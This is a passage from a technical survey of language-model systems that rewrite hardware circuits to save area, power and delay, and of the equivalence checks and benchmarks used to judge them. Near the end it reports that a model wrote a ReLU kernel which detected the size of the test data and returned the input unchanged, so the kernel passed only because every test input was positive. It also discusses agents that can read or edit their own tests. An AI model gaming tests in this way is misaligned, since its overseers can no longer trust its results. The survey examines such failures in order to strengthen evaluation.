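| Sparse-matrix calculation | 26% | 0% |
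| Repeated subexpressions | 33% | 28% |
| Adder | 25% | 2% |
| Vending machine | 7% | 37% |
| Fourier transform | 23% | 21% |

For the sparse-matrix circuit and the adder, the tool found nearly all of the savings. For the vending machine, the rewrite saved more with tool optimisation than without it. The average saving with tool optimisation is 18% on these five circuits and 54% on the five state machines, so the overall average of 36% depends heavily on the state machines. The paper's abstract gives maximum improvements over earlier methods of 43.9% in power, 62.5% in delay and 51.1% in area. These maximums are a poor guide to a typical circuit, and on one state machine the delay nearly doubled, from 1.23 to 2.42 ns.

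ASPEN, a 2025 system that Ping and colleagues describe briefly, uses a language model to guide rewriting with e-graphs, which ROVER also uses. A program applies the rewrite rules until they produce nothing new or it reaches a limit, then extracts the best-scoring form. An e-graph can grow very quickly, so the choice of rules matters a lot.

The systems described so far depend on knowledge that people wrote down. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPPA*, set out to generate such knowledge from raw code. They collected about 130,000 Verilog files from GitHub, selected 100,000 of medium size, and had a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, rewrite each 50 times, which produced more than five million pairs of original and rewritten code. The system tested and synthesised the rewrites, then kept the quarter of the designs whose working versions varied most in PPA. From these it took the equivalent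 pairs that differed by more than 5%.

A language model then proposed two rules to explain each difference. A rule consists of a sample of inefficient code, a condition for when the rule applies, and an action. To test a rule, the system applied it to the original circuit several times and scored each attempt as

s = 0.25 + 0.5 × (improvement achieved / improvement in the original pair),

limited to the range from 0 to 1, with 0 for a broken circuit. A rewrite that works but saves nothing scores 0.25, and one that reproduces the whole improvement scores 0.75. Only rules that averaged above 0.7 entered the library, so a rule had to reproduce nearly the full improvement on average. In the end, 101,987 rules passed.

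To optimise a new circuit, the model first generates a rule that might help. The system retrieves the three most similar rules from the library, and the model adapts them to the circuit and writes new versions of it. A beam search repeats this process, keeping the best few versions at each step. A quarter of a version's score depends on how different it is from its parent versions, which prevents the search from filling up with near-copies.

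On 60 circuits from RTLRewriter's collection, synthesised with open-source tools, AutoPPA reduced area by 15.3% on average. It used DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that is weak by current standards. The same model reduced area by 11.2% when it wrote the same number of versions without AutoPPA's rules or search, so most of the gain came from making 210 attempts and choosing the best.

Li and colleagues also compared the learned library with 12 rules that a Verilog engineer wrote in 16 hours. With a smaller model and 50 attempts, the learned rules reduced area by 8.8%, the engineer's rules by 6.6%, and searching without any rules by 6.4%, so the engineer's rules hardly helped. This is weak evidence against human knowledge in general, because the comparison used only 12 rules from one engineer with a little over two years' experience.

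Li and colleagues also tested AutoPPA on SymRTLO's five algorithm circuits, using a commercial tool. AutoPPA reduced their area by 18% to 19%, about the same as SymRTLO's 18%, though the manufacturing processes and tool settings differed. On the sparse-matrix circuit, where SymRTLO's saving had disappeared, AutoPPA saved 28% to 30%, and DeepSeek-V3 on its own achieved the same saving.

These runs also show that optimising only one measure can worsen another. Average delay rose by 12% to 15%. In the 12-nanometre version of the vending machine, area fell by 21%, but delay rose by more than half, from 0.23 to 0.36 ns.

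### Training the model on one circuit

In all the systems above, the model's weights stay fixed during the search, so anything the model learns about a circuit has to fit in its prompt. TTT-RTL (for "test-time training"), a system by Zhou and colleagues, continues to train the model while it works on a single circuit.

The system keeps a pool of up to 500 versions. At each step it picks four parents, favouring high scores and versions it has rarely used, and the model writes four new versions from each. Each version then receives a reward of

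r = 0.1 × syntax + 1 × function + 10 × (M₀ / M),

where M is the version's PPA product and M₀ is the product of a human-written reference. The system stops at the first failed test, so code that doesn't compile earns at most 0.1. A working version that only matches the reference earns 0.1 + 1 + 10 = 11.1, and one that halves the product earns 21.1. A training update then makes the model more likely to write versions like the successful ones, and the process repeats for 100 steps.

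The usual way to train a model on rewards improves its average attempt, but an engineer needs only one excellent circuit. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a rule that concentrates on the best attempt in each group. A version's advantage, which sets how strongly the update encourages or discourages it, is

A = e^(βr) / (average of e^(βr) over the other versions from the same parent) − 1.

The system recalculates β so that the weighting is about equally uneven in every group. Suppose three of four versions score 11.1 and the fourth scores 21.1. A standard method, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, gives the best version +1.7 and the others −0.6. The new rule gives the best version about +12 and the others −0.8.

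The first test used RTLLM v2.0, a set of 49 small circuits, with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B and Yosys. TTT-RTL produced a working version of 48 of them. On the 44 circuits that all the compared systems could handle, it cut the PPA product by a geometric mean of 65.1%, compared with 26.1% for REvolution. REvolution's figures come from an earlier paper that used a different model, GPT-4o-mini, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

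A 65% cut in the product corresponds to a cut of only about 30% in each of area, delay and power. Some individual results are hard to believe. The product of an 8-bit adder fell to 1.4% of the reference, which would require, for example, all three measures to fall to about a quarter of their reference values. The product of a simple state machine fell to 1.1%. Such results suggest a problem with the measurement or the functional check more than a better circuit. Zhou and colleagues mention that the timing tool reported zero delay for a few designs, which reduces the product to a measure of area alone. The median improvement, which such outliers barely affect, was 47%, or roughly 19% on each measure.

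The second test used a block from the XuanTie C910, an open-source processor core. The block helps with floating-point addition by predicting where the first 1 will appear in a 24-bit result. The original code checks the 24 positions one after another, and Yosys turns this into a long chain of logic. The best rewrite splits the positions into six groups of four, finds the first group that contains a 1, and then finds the first 1 within it. Delay fell from 2,191 to 1,315 ps and area from 1,553 to 1,051 µm², so their product (this test left out power) fell by 59.4%.

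The 59.4% figure comes from the best single run. Zhou and colleagues also report four repeat runs with the same method, whose average reward corresponds to a cut of about 52%. These four runs vary so little that none of them could have reached 59.4%. The best run also used an automatic adjustment of β's target, which added 14 percentage points in the single-run comparison but had an effect too small to distinguish from chance in the repeated runs.

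Other runs on this block tested the parts of the system separately, with the adjustment switched off. The basic system cut the product by 45%. The reduction was 36% with the standard training rule and 13% when every attempt had to start from scratch. The untrained model, also starting from scratch each time, wrote no working version in 3,200 attempts. Training clearly helps this small model, but no run combined an untrained model with the pool of earlier versions, so it isn't clear how much of the gain a good search could have achieved without training.

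### Changing the synthesis algorithm as well

Ouyang and colleagues' system, published in November 2026, divides a circuit into regions. In each round, it chooses whether to change the RTL or the synthesis algorithm for each region.

A statistical model called a Gaussian process first proposes a kind of change to the region. It compares the region's structure with that of regions the system has already worked on, and predicts the improvement from each kind of change and how uncertain each prediction is. The system adds a bonus for uncertainty, so it sometimes tries changes whose effects are uncertain. A language model then reviews the proposal against the code and makes the final choice. Other language-model agents either rewrite the region's RTL or edit the algorithm that ABC, an open-source logic optimiser, applies to that region. Each change must pass an equivalence check before the system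 measures its effect on the whole circuit.

Changes that help separately may not help together. The system therefore adds them one at a time, starting with the most useful, and keeps each only if the score for the whole circuit improves. In one round on a processor, it accepted an RTL rewrite and then a change to the synthesis algorithm. It skipped a third change, a rewritten comparison, because synthesis produced the same circuit with or without it. When Ouyang and colleagues combined the changes without this testing, the average result went from a 1.2% reduction in area to a 1.9% increase.

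The score is a weighted sum of the relative changes in four measures: WNS (40%), TNS (30%), area (15%) and power (15%). In practice, timing accounts for even more of the score than its combined 70% weight. On the same processor, WNS improved from −980 to +110 ps, TNS fell to zero, area fell by about 1% and power by about 15%. The score improved by 0.77, of which timing contributed 0.745. Timing can change by 100% or more, whereas area rarely changes by more than a few per cent in these designs, so the search can raise the score very little by saving area.

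Over the 16 designs and ten rounds, the system improved WNS by 103% on average, TNS by 88%, power by 13% and area by 1%. A WNS improvement above 100% means that the slowest path, which originally missed the clock deadline, now meets it with time to spare. Ouyang and colleagues had set each clock so that the original circuit missed it by about 40% of the period, so the slowest path went from about 1.4 clock periods to just under one, a reduction of roughly 30%. The system still clearly outperformed Dr. RTL and RTLScout under the same conditions. Self-Evolved ABC, which changes only the synthesis algorithm, improved WNS by 2%.

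ABC synthesised the netlists, and a commercial tool measured them. Part of the gain therefore comes from fixing weaknesses in ABC, and a team that uses a commercial synthesis tool can't edit that tool's algorithms in the same way.

### What a search costs

Few of the papers give a full account of the cost, and they count it in different units.

| System | Language model | Work per circuit |
|---|---|---|
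| POET | GPT-4o-mini | 100 new versions, with up to 3 repairs each |
| SymRTLO | GPT-4o | best of 10 working versions |
| AutoPPA | DeepSeek-V3 or 7-billion-parameter models | 15 to 210 versions |
| TTT-RTL | Qwen3-8B | 1,600 or 3,200 versions and 100 training steps |
| RTLScout | GLM 5.2 | for the multiplier, 36 agent runs of up to 30 steps, then 1,800 synthesis runs and 700 gate-level optimisations of 20 minutes |
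| Ouyang and colleagues' system | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 rounds, with at least one synthesis run for each region changed |

POET uses at most about 110 synthesis runs per circuit, including those for its initial population, and up to 400 model calls to write and repair the new versions. AutoPPA's figure excludes the one-off work of building its library, which took five million rewrites.

*RTLScout* is the only one of these papers to report a cost. Optimising the multiplier cost $65.07, of which $52.55 went on model calls and the rest on 313 core-hours. The gate-level optimiser on its own cost $9.70. Adding the language model reduced the multiplier's area by a further 12 µm² and its delay by a further 51 ps.

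Generating more versions of a circuit saves more area, but the gains diminish. When AutoPPA generated 14 times as many versions per circuit, 210 instead of 15, its area saving rose from 9.6% to 15.3%. The same increase raised the saving from 9.0% to 11.2% for DeepSeek-V3 without AutoPPA's rules and search.

These budgets are practical because most of the test circuits are small. Wang, Ye and colleagues note that one synthesis run on a complex design can take hours or days. Making 200 attempts would then take weeks, unless a team had enough computers and tool licences to run many at once. SymRTLO reduces the number of runs by getting more rewrites right the first time. Its first attempt worked in 97.5% of cases, compared with 46% for GPT-4o alone.

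Two papers from November 2026 try to avoid synthesising unpromising versions of a circuit. *PRISM* runs Design Compiler, a commercial synthesis tool, on only a few versions. It chooses them by their predicted quality, the uncertainty of that prediction and how much they differ from the others, which avoids synthesising near-duplicates. *Mind the Delta* removes weak versions early with a selection method that needs no training and can stop at any point.

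## How is the rewritten circuit checked?

Before an optimisation system measures a rewrite's area, power or delay, it has to check that the circuit still works. The order matters because a circuit that does less usually needs fewer gates. When DeepSeek R1 rewrote a 32-bit subtractor in Lu and colleagues' tests, area fell by 9% and power by 13%, but the new circuit failed its functional check. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026), a benchmark for RTL written by language models, therefore gives a broken design a score of zero, however small it is. If a fault only lowered the score, a large enough saving could make up for it.

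### What happens without a check

*When Is RTL Better?* (Hou and Pan, October 2026) measured how often an evaluator prefers a broken circuit when nobody tests the circuit's behaviour. Hou and Pan wrote six small circuits and made two faulty versions of each. Every faulty version compiles and synthesises normally but breaks one requirement. Six automatic evaluators then judged all twelve pairs of correct and faulty circuits.

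One evaluator chose whichever circuit had fewer cells after synthesis with Yosys. Of the twelve pairs, it chose the faulty version in six and the correct version in five, and rated one a tie. It got the five right only because the faulty version happened to be larger. Evaluators that checked only whether the code compiled or synthesised rated all twelve pairs as ties. An evaluator that first tested the relevant requirement rejected all twelve faulty versions.

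These are the six pairs in which the cell count favoured the faulty circuit:

| Circuit | Fault | Cells, correct | Cells, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | Always favours the same requester | 82 | 17 |
| Arbiter | Moves on before the current grant is accepted | 82 | 80 |
| Multiplier | Treats signed numbers as unsigned | 1,822 | 1,547 |
| Protected register | Lock can be undone without a reset | 352 | 351 |
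| Key store | Loading a key overrides erasing it | 391 | 390 |
| Checksum unit | Drops its answer if the receiver is not ready | 84 | 83 |

An arbiter selects which of several blocks may use a shared resource, such as a memory. The correct version gives the blocks turns by storing which one it served last and starting its next search from the one after. The first faulty version searches in the same fixed order every time. If blocks 0 and 2 both request the resource in every cycle, the correct arbiter serves them in the order 0, 2, 0, 2, while the faulty one serves 0, 0, 0, 0 and never serves block 2. The faulty arbiter has 79% fewer cells because it doesn't need to store a position or rotate the search. A test in which only one block makes a request at a time would not reveal the fault, because both versions would serve that block.

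Four of the six false savings are only one or two cells, so Hou and Pan also tried ignoring small differences. With a threshold of 5%, two faulty circuits, the unfair arbiter and the unsigned multiplier, still counted as smaller than the correct versions. With a threshold of 10%, those two still counted as smaller, and the correct circuit no longer counted as smaller in any pair. A threshold removes trivial savings but keeps the largest ones, which an optimiser would be most likely to select.

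Hou and Pan planted these faults themselves, so the first study can't show how often language models make such errors. For a second study, they took 290 circuits that two language models had written for 29 tasks in an early version of the RTLLM benchmark (TTT-RTL used a later version). In 215 cases, the benchmark's reference circuit was valid and Yosys produced a cell count for both circuits. The model's circuit had fewer cells in 98 of these cases, but only 17 of those 98 circuits passed the functional test, while 72 failed and nine had no clear result.

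That makes 81 unsupported improvements, or 37.7% of the 215 comparisons. They make up 83% of the cases in which the model seemed to beat the reference. They occurred in 18 of the 25 tasks with a valid reference, so the result isn't due to a few unusual circuits. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the 95% interval around the 37.7% figure is wide, from 25% to 51%.

The rate for a current optimisation system is probably much lower, because the models were old and wrote circuits from descriptions instead of starting from working code. Current systems also run some kind of functional test, so their results depend on how many faults that test misses.

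### How rewrites fail

The 40 faulty rewrites that Lu and colleagues inspected failed in three main ways, one of which is the excessive pipelining described earlier.

- **Wrong control conditions.** A comparator might use `a >= b` where the original used `a > b`. The two differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens for one in 256 random pairs of 8-bit numbers and one in 4.3 billion pairs of 32-bit numbers.
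- **Excessive pipelining.** An added register makes a result arrive one cycle late. If a state machine needs that result to choose its next state, it chooses on the basis of an old value.
- **Faulty resource sharing.** Two operations share a register, and the circuit reads it while it still holds the other operation's result. This may work when the operations are far apart and fail only when one closely follows the other.

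All three kinds of faulty circuit can give correct outputs most of the time, so a check has to reach the unusual cases.

### Simulation with a testbench

Simulation shows that a circuit gives the right outputs for the inputs tried. It's quick, works on large designs and can handle any change in timing that the testbench's author allows for. But it can't cover every input. A circuit with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ input combinations, and trying a billion of them per second would take 585 years. If the circuit also has registers, its output depends on earlier inputs, so the testbench would have to try sequences of inputs too. *RTLLM* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, acknowledges that a design can pass all of its tests and still be wrong.

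Random inputs are especially bad at finding rare conditions. Suppose a circuit reports whether two 32-bit numbers are equal:

```
eq = (a == b);      // original
eq = 0;             // faulty rewrite, which needs no gates at all
```

The chance that 10,000 random pairs include one with two equal values is about 1 in 430,000, so the faulty version would almost certainly pass. For this reason, *ARES* (2026), an optimisation system, tests its rewrites with 10,000 random inputs and also requires a formal proof of equivalence.

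An engineer can measure the quality of a testbench by mutation testing, which means planting faults in a correct circuit and counting how many the testbench catches. Bhadra wrote a program that makes small changes, such as reversing a comparison, inverting an output or deleting an assignment, and applied it to the RTLLM v2.0 benchmark. Of the benchmark's 50 designs, 46 could run in this set-up. Their testbenches caught a median of 74% of the planted faults, and three caught none.

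The testbenches did worse on designs with more places to plant a fault. The median detection rate was 100% among the third of designs with the fewest planted faults and 61% among the third with the most. These figures may slightly understate the quality of the tests, because some changes to the code don't affect what the circuit does, so no test could catch them. But that doesn't explain the worst cases, such as the testbench for the 8-bit adder, which passed a version whose sum was inverted.

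TTT-RTL's implausibly good 8-bit adder came from the same benchmark. Given Bhadra's finding, passing the benchmark's testbench would be almost no evidence that this adder works, though the finding doesn't prove that it is broken.

Reference circuits can be wrong as well. One of RTLLM's dividers fails its own testbench, giving wrong answers for divisions such as 123 ÷ 123. Hou and Pan found the same divider invalid and left it out of their second study.

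### Testing against the original design

A testbench needs the correct output for every input, and language models make mistakes when working these outputs out, especially when they have to track registers over many cycles. In optimisation, the original circuit can supply them instead. Running two versions on the same inputs and comparing their outputs is called differential testing.

For POET, Ping and colleagues build the testbench in four steps:

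1. A language model reads the original code and summarises its inputs and outputs, its reset behaviour and its function.
2. From the summary, the model writes input sequences for typical operation, boundary values and unusual cases.
3. A simulator runs the original circuit on these inputs and records its outputs.
4. A program combines the inputs and recorded outputs into a testbench, then confirms that the original passes it.

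The language model chooses what to test but doesn't have to predict any outputs. When Ping and colleagues had the model write the whole testbench instead, the number of designs with a correct final circuit fell from 40 to 35. They also inspected the testbenches by hand and ran a separate equivalence check with Yosys, so the figure of 40 doesn't depend only on POET's tests.

Differential testing avoids errors in the expected outputs, but the tests can still miss important inputs. If the model's summary of an arbiter doesn't mention fairness, its test sequences may never have two blocks request access at the same time. Ping and colleagues define a rewrite as equivalent if it passes the testbench, which is too strong, since a pass only shows that the two circuits agree on the tested inputs. Differential testing also preserves any bug in the original circuit, because it treats the original's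 output as correct.

A cycle-by-cycle comparison also rejects legitimate pipelining, because pipelining delays every output. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026) describes a benchmark that, for designs where timing may change, compares the original's outputs with the new circuit's outputs shifted by 0 to 16 cycles. The rewrite passes if any one shift makes all the outputs match. This test accepts correct pipelines, but also rewrites whose delay would break a neighbouring block.

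### Combinational equivalence checking

An equivalence checker covers all inputs by analysing the logic instead of simulating it. The simplest kind assumes that the two versions of the circuit have the same registers and compares only the combinational logic, which is the gates between the registers.

The checker treats the value stored in each register as an ordinary input and the value about to enter it as an output. It gives both versions the same inputs and connects each pair of matching outputs to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when they differ. A program called a SAT solver then searches for an input that makes one of these gates output 1. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the two versions' outputs match for every input and every stored value. Since both versions also start in the same state, they behave identically in every cycle. If the solver finds such an input, that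 input is a counterexample. For the faulty equality circuit above, it could return a = 0, b = 0 almost at once.

A counterexample also helps with repair, because it gives a language model a specific case to fix. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026), a system called LOCA rebuilds readable RTL from a netlist, one small piece of logic at a time. If a proof fails, the language model receives the counterexample and can try again up to twice. If the proof still fails, LOCA keeps the original gates for that piece.

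The first limitation of this method is false alarms. Suppose a state machine uses one-hot encoding, so that exactly one of the bits `s[0]`, `s[1]` and `s[2]` is on, and the signals `a`, `b` and `c` are one bit wide:

```
y = s[0] ? a : s[1] ? b : c;                  // original
y = (s[0] & a) | (s[1] & b) | (s[2] & c);     // rewrite
```

The original and the rewrite agree in all three states the machine can reach. But the checker allows any stored value, including one with `s[0]` and `s[1]` both on. In that case, the original outputs `a` and the rewrite outputs `a | b`, so the checker reports a difference that can never occur in use.

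The second limitation is that the registers in the two designs must correspond one to one. The checker cannot pair them this way if a rewrite re-encodes a state machine, narrows a counter or adds a pipeline stage. Large arithmetic blocks are hard to check even when the registers match, because two multipliers with different internal structures share few intermediate values, and a general-purpose SAT solver may time out before proving them equal.

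### Sequential equivalence checking

A sequential equivalence checker starts both circuits from reset and checks whether any sequence of inputs could make their outputs differ. It can therefore compare circuits whose registers differ and ignore states that never occur. Chang and colleagues use it for their clock-gating rewrites, which change when registers update. Their system accepts a rewrite only if it is proven equivalent, uses less power than the last accepted version, meets the clock target and adds no more than 10% to the original circuit's area.

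One way to check the rewritten circuit is to check it over a fixed number of cycles. The checker makes a copy of the logic for each cycle, joins the copies together and runs a SAT solver on the result. This covers every input sequence of that length but no later cycles. A 20-cycle check from reset would miss a fault that appears when a 16-bit counter overflows after 65,536 cycles.

Induction can cover any number of cycles. The checker looks for a relation between the two circuits that holds at reset and, if it holds in one cycle, must hold in the next. Take the earlier counter from 0 to 9, narrowed from 32 bits to four:

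```
if (n == 9) n <= 0; else n <= n + 1;     // original, n has 32 bits
if (m == 9) m <= 0; else m <= m + 1;     // rewrite, m has 4 bits
```

The obvious relation is n = m. It holds at reset, when both are 0, but the induction step fails, because if both were 15, n would go to 16 and m would wrap to 0. The counters never reach 15, but n = m alone doesn't rule that out. The stronger relation "n = m, and n is at most 9" works. If both are 9, they go to 0, and if both are lower, they go up by one and stay within the limit. This proves that the two counters are always equal, without following them through a full count.

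Finding such a relation is the hard part, and a large design may need one that involves hundreds of registers. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026) explains that general sequential checking is also PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than combinational checking. Combinational checking is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but a single input is enough to expose a difference. In sequential checking, the shortest input sequence that exposes a difference can be extremely long.

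The difficulty of the check depends on the edit. If a rewrite only moves registers, checking whether a proposed relation can be used in a proof by induction is again coNP-complete. If the rewrite also changes how the registers calculate their next values, verifying it requires solving the general problem.

Sequential proofs can be quick on modest designs. LOCA's last two proofs together take 2 seconds for a typical design and 251 seconds for the slowest, with a limit of 600 seconds each. The proofs still restrict the size of design LOCA can handle, and one remedy is to divide the design. *FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a C program that defines what the hardware should calculate. It splits the program into its functions, has a language model write RTL for each, and proves each piece correct before using it in a larger one. Its largest test design has more than 1,000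 lines of RTL.

FormalRTL handles pipelining by specifying how many cycles a result should take and comparing the RTL with the C program after that many cycles. Such a check has to allow new inputs to arrive while earlier ones are still in the pipeline. For example, if the earlier pipelined circuit for a × b + c lacked the register that delays `c`, it would still give the right answer when all three inputs stay constant for two cycles. It would fail only when new inputs arrive every cycle, because it would then add the next `c` to the current product.

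Lu and colleagues use Formality, a commercial equivalence checker, and add simulation for edits that change timing. This is sensible, but the assurance about timing for those edits comes from a testbench.

When a proof runs out of time, the rewrite may still be correct. *GRADE-RTL* (Susan, Shivaranjani and colleagues, 2026) counts an unfinished proof as a failure. This is the safe choice, but it favours cautious rewrites, since a major restructuring is harder to prove. A finished proof also does not measure the quality of the circuit. In the same study, two language models each wrote a motor-style feedback controller that passed the equivalence check against the same reference. One was 10% smaller than the reference and the other was more than five times as large as the reference.

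### Why a long search needs a stronger check

A search makes a weak check more dangerous because it tries many versions and keeps the best. Suppose 30% of a model's rewrites are broken and the testbench catches 95% of those. A single rewrite then has a 1.5% chance of being broken and passing anyway. Across 200 independent rewrites, the chance that at least one broken rewrite passes is 95%, and the expected number is three. If dropping a function saves more area than any correct rewrite, the search will select one of the broken rewrites that passed.

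In an evolutionary search, the broken version can also become a parent, so later versions inherit the fault. If the system trains its model during the search, a high score for a broken version also trains the model to produce more versions like it.

Tests that cover too few kinds of input can pass a wrong program, as happened with software for graphics processors. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) examines programs that language models wrote to speed up common calculations. One task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that recognised the size of the test data and returned the data unchanged. The program passed because all the test inputs were positive, and a single negative input would have made it fail. It ran 374 times as fast as the original, the largest speed-up in the benchmark.

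Hardware agents have similar opportunities if they can see or edit the tests. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) recommends giving an agent useful error messages while it works but keeping a separate set of tests for the final score. Bhadra's benchmark does this and disqualifies any agent that edits the tests, but Bhadra later discovered that a rule restricting which files the agents could read was not in force during the published runs. The benchmark also requires an equivalence check for three of its eight optimisation and repair tasks, but not for the area-reduction task, where the check matters most.

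Stronger checks remove many false successes. *REFORGE* (2026) describes a system that repairs bugs in RTL and would have reported 3.9 times as many repairs if it had relied on testbenches alone. Some of that difference comes from security and other checks, so it doesn't measure only functional faults. Ping and colleagues' comparison is more relevant here because it used the same optimiser on the same circuits. Better testbenches eliminated all five broken results, although 40 small circuits can't show how well this works on larger ones.

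A practical system can use quick checks during the search and leave the proof until later. *PRISM*, for instance, discards any version whose simulated outputs differ from the original's. Researchers have also trained models to predict whether two circuits are equivalent. According to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026), such models can filter out poor candidates but can't replace a proof, because they only estimate whether the circuits match. But if the proof comes only at the end, most of the search may have gone into improving a broken circuit.

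Another approach builds the check into the programming language. *CktFormalizer* (2026) has a model write circuits in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Lean's type system rejects some unsafe edits immediately. This limits the changes the optimiser can make, but full equivalence proofs could allow more extensive changes to be made safely.

Formal proofs depend on their assumptions. For example, an engineer may tell the checker that two signals are never on together. If they can both be on in the real chip, the proof doesn't apply. In FormalRTL, a language model writes the file that sets these conditions and specifies when to compare the outputs. A mistake in that file could exclude the inputs that would reveal a fault, so a person needs to review it as carefully as the circuit.

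## Do the test sets measure real improvements?

Even when a rewrite is correct, its reported saving may come from a poorly written original or a weak synthesis tool. Most of the results described so far come from a few public collections of small circuits, so a weakness in one collection affects many papers.

### The re-test of RTLRewriter's circuits

With RTLRewriter, Yao and colleagues released 54 pairs of circuits, each consisting of an original and a version optimised by experts. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues synthesised these pairs again under five settings. They used Yosys and two modes of Design Compiler, the ordinary one (`compile`) and the strongest (`compile_ultra`), with clock periods of 1 ns and 0.1 ns. Eleven pairs failed to synthesise, mainly because of syntax errors. For the other 43, the expert's version compared with the original as follows:

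| Tool and clock | Better | Mixed | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yosys | 24 | – | 13 | 6 |
| Design Compiler, ordinary mode, 1 ns | 16 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| Design Compiler, ordinary mode, 0.1 ns | 15 | 9 | 13 | 6 |
| Design Compiler, strongest mode, 1 ns | 13 | 1 | 21 | 8 |
| Design Compiler, strongest mode, 0.1 ns | 11 | 3 | 22 | 7 |

"Mixed" means that one measure improved while another got worse. The Yosys row has no mixed results because it compares only the number of cells, as earlier papers did. Some of the drop from 24 to 16 may therefore come from the added requirement that a version not get worse on power or timing. The number of unchanged pairs is 13 in both rows. It rises to 21 when the tool goes from its ordinary mode to its strongest, which is the clearest sign that the tool is cancelling out the edits.

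One circuit, case 9 in the paper's appendix, shows how large the effect can be:

| Version of case 9 | Area, Yosys (µm²) | Area, Design Compiler's strongest mode, 1 ns (µm²) | Power, same mode (mW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,010 | 886 | 0.64 |
| Expert's rewrite | 927 | 965 | 0.98 |
| RTLRewriter's rewrite | 1,173 | 1,342 | 1.08 |

Under Yosys, the expert's rewrite reduces the area by 54% and RTLRewriter's by 42%. But Design Compiler reduces the unedited original to 886 µm², smaller than either rewrite under either tool. Both rewrites make optimisations that Design Compiler, the stronger tool, can make automatically, and they seem to make the structure harder for it to optimise.

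The 12 pairs that Lu and colleagues could synthesise from the RTLRewriter paper itself did particularly badly. The expert's version was better in 11 of them under Yosys, but in only four under the strongest mode at 1 ns. Yao and colleagues also released versions written by their system, 12 of which could be synthesised. Eight of these were better under Yosys, five under the ordinary mode and three under the strongest. The summary lists none of the 12 as worse under the strongest mode, but according to the appendix at least two, including case 9, were larger and used more power.

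Some of the gains are robust. Under the strongest mode, RTLRewriter's version of case 4 is 39% smaller than the original and uses 35% less power, whereas the expert's version is 9% larger. However, the re-test compares only synthesis results, and Abdelatty, Nouh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pluto* that the collection has no testbenches. A rewritten circuit could therefore be smaller because it does less than the original.

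Other researchers have made Yao and colleagues' circuits a standard benchmark by reusing them, although Lu and colleagues note that Yao's group never presented them as one. SymRTLO, AutoPPA and RTLScout report results on them, and *LongRTL* (2026) describes a library of 55 optimised templates that appears to come from the same collection. *ARES* takes only two of its 24 test circuits from that collection. It uses a commercial synthesis tool because, with a weaker one, the gains attributed to the language model would include those from rewrites that commercial tools make anyway.

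### RTL-OPT, the proposed replacement

Lu and colleagues wrote their own benchmark, RTL-OPT, which supplied many of the examples in earlier sections. (It is unrelated to RTLOpt, a set of pipelining and clock-gating examples from IBM's *Enhancing LLMs for HDL Code Optimization Using Domain Knowledge Injection*.) Hardware engineers wrote a weaker and a stronger version of each circuit by hand. The weaker version works correctly and follows a realistic coding style, but leaves out a particular optimisation, such as a narrower register or a shared multiplier. The circuits range from a 2-bit comparator with about ten cells to a 32-bit divider with 14,400.

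To score a language model, the benchmark gives it the weaker version and synthesises the model's rewrite with Design Compiler and a 45-nanometre library. If the rewrite passes the functional check, the benchmark compares it with both the weaker version and the engineers' improved one.

The benchmark had 36 circuits in January 2026. By March, Ping and colleagues were testing POET on 40, and AlphaNeural's *RTL-OPT*, a copy of the dataset's description, also gives 40. The later list adds five names and drops a multiplexer called `mux`. `mux` may not have been original, because both of its versions exactly match case 10 in RTLRewriter's collection in cell count, area and power under the strongest mode.

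In the paper's summary, the engineers' version is better in 35 of the 36 pairs under the strongest mode with a 1 ns clock. The per-circuit figures in its appendix support a lower number:

| Setting | Summary | Count from the per-circuit figures |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest mode, 1 ns | 35 better, 1 mixed | 31 better, 4 mixed, 1 same |
| Ordinary mode, 0.1 ns | 23 better, 13 mixed | 13 better, 22 mixed, 1 worse |
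| Yosys, number of cells | 33 better, 3 same | 24 better, 3 same, 7 worse, 2 missing |

Under the strongest mode, the two versions of `mul` have identical results. The improved `comparator_16bit` uses less power but more area. The improved `gray` uses 22% less power but 4% more area. The improved `mult_if` uses 7% less area but 17% more power. The improved `divider_16bit` is less than half the size of its original, but its worst path misses the clock by 3.83 ns instead of 3.43 ns. At least one of the 31 "better" results is negligible, since the area of `register` falls from 8,745 to 8,744 µm².

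Even after these corrections, the pairs are much better than the ones they replace. Under the strongest mode, the engineers' edits help in 31 of 36 cases, compared with 13 of 43 in RTLRewriter's collection.

### The same pair can have different winners

The appendix also shows how often the tool and its settings decide which version is smaller. These are the changes in area when the engineers' version replaces the weaker one:

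| Circuit | Yosys | Strongest mode, 1 ns | Ordinary mode, 0.1 ns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit comparator | +69% | +19% | −31% |
| Adder-subtractor | +23% | −29% | −20% |
| Large multiplexer | +34% | −1% | −35% |
| 16-bit subtractor | +2% | −3% | +18% |

An optimiser that used Yosys to choose between these versions would always pick the worse one. A weak tool can therefore hide real improvements as well as exaggerate false ones.

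The clock target determines what the tool optimises for. With a 1 ns clock, 30 of the 36 original circuits are already fast enough. Lu and colleagues record a slack of zero for all 30, so an edit that makes one of them faster gets no credit, and the test mostly measures area and power.

A 0.1 ns clock corresponds to 10 GHz, and none of the originals meets it. Design Compiler then uses larger gates and duplicate logic to reduce the delay, and every difference in speed counts. An edit that saves area but reduces speed looks like a clear improvement at 1 ns but a trade-off at 0.1 ns. This is probably why the summary's number of better pairs falls from 35 to 24 under the strongest mode.

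Neither clock suits all the circuits, because a 2-bit comparator and a 32-bit divider need different clock targets. Ouyang and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a separate clock for each design. This makes speed count equally in every design, but it also favours systems that optimise for speed.

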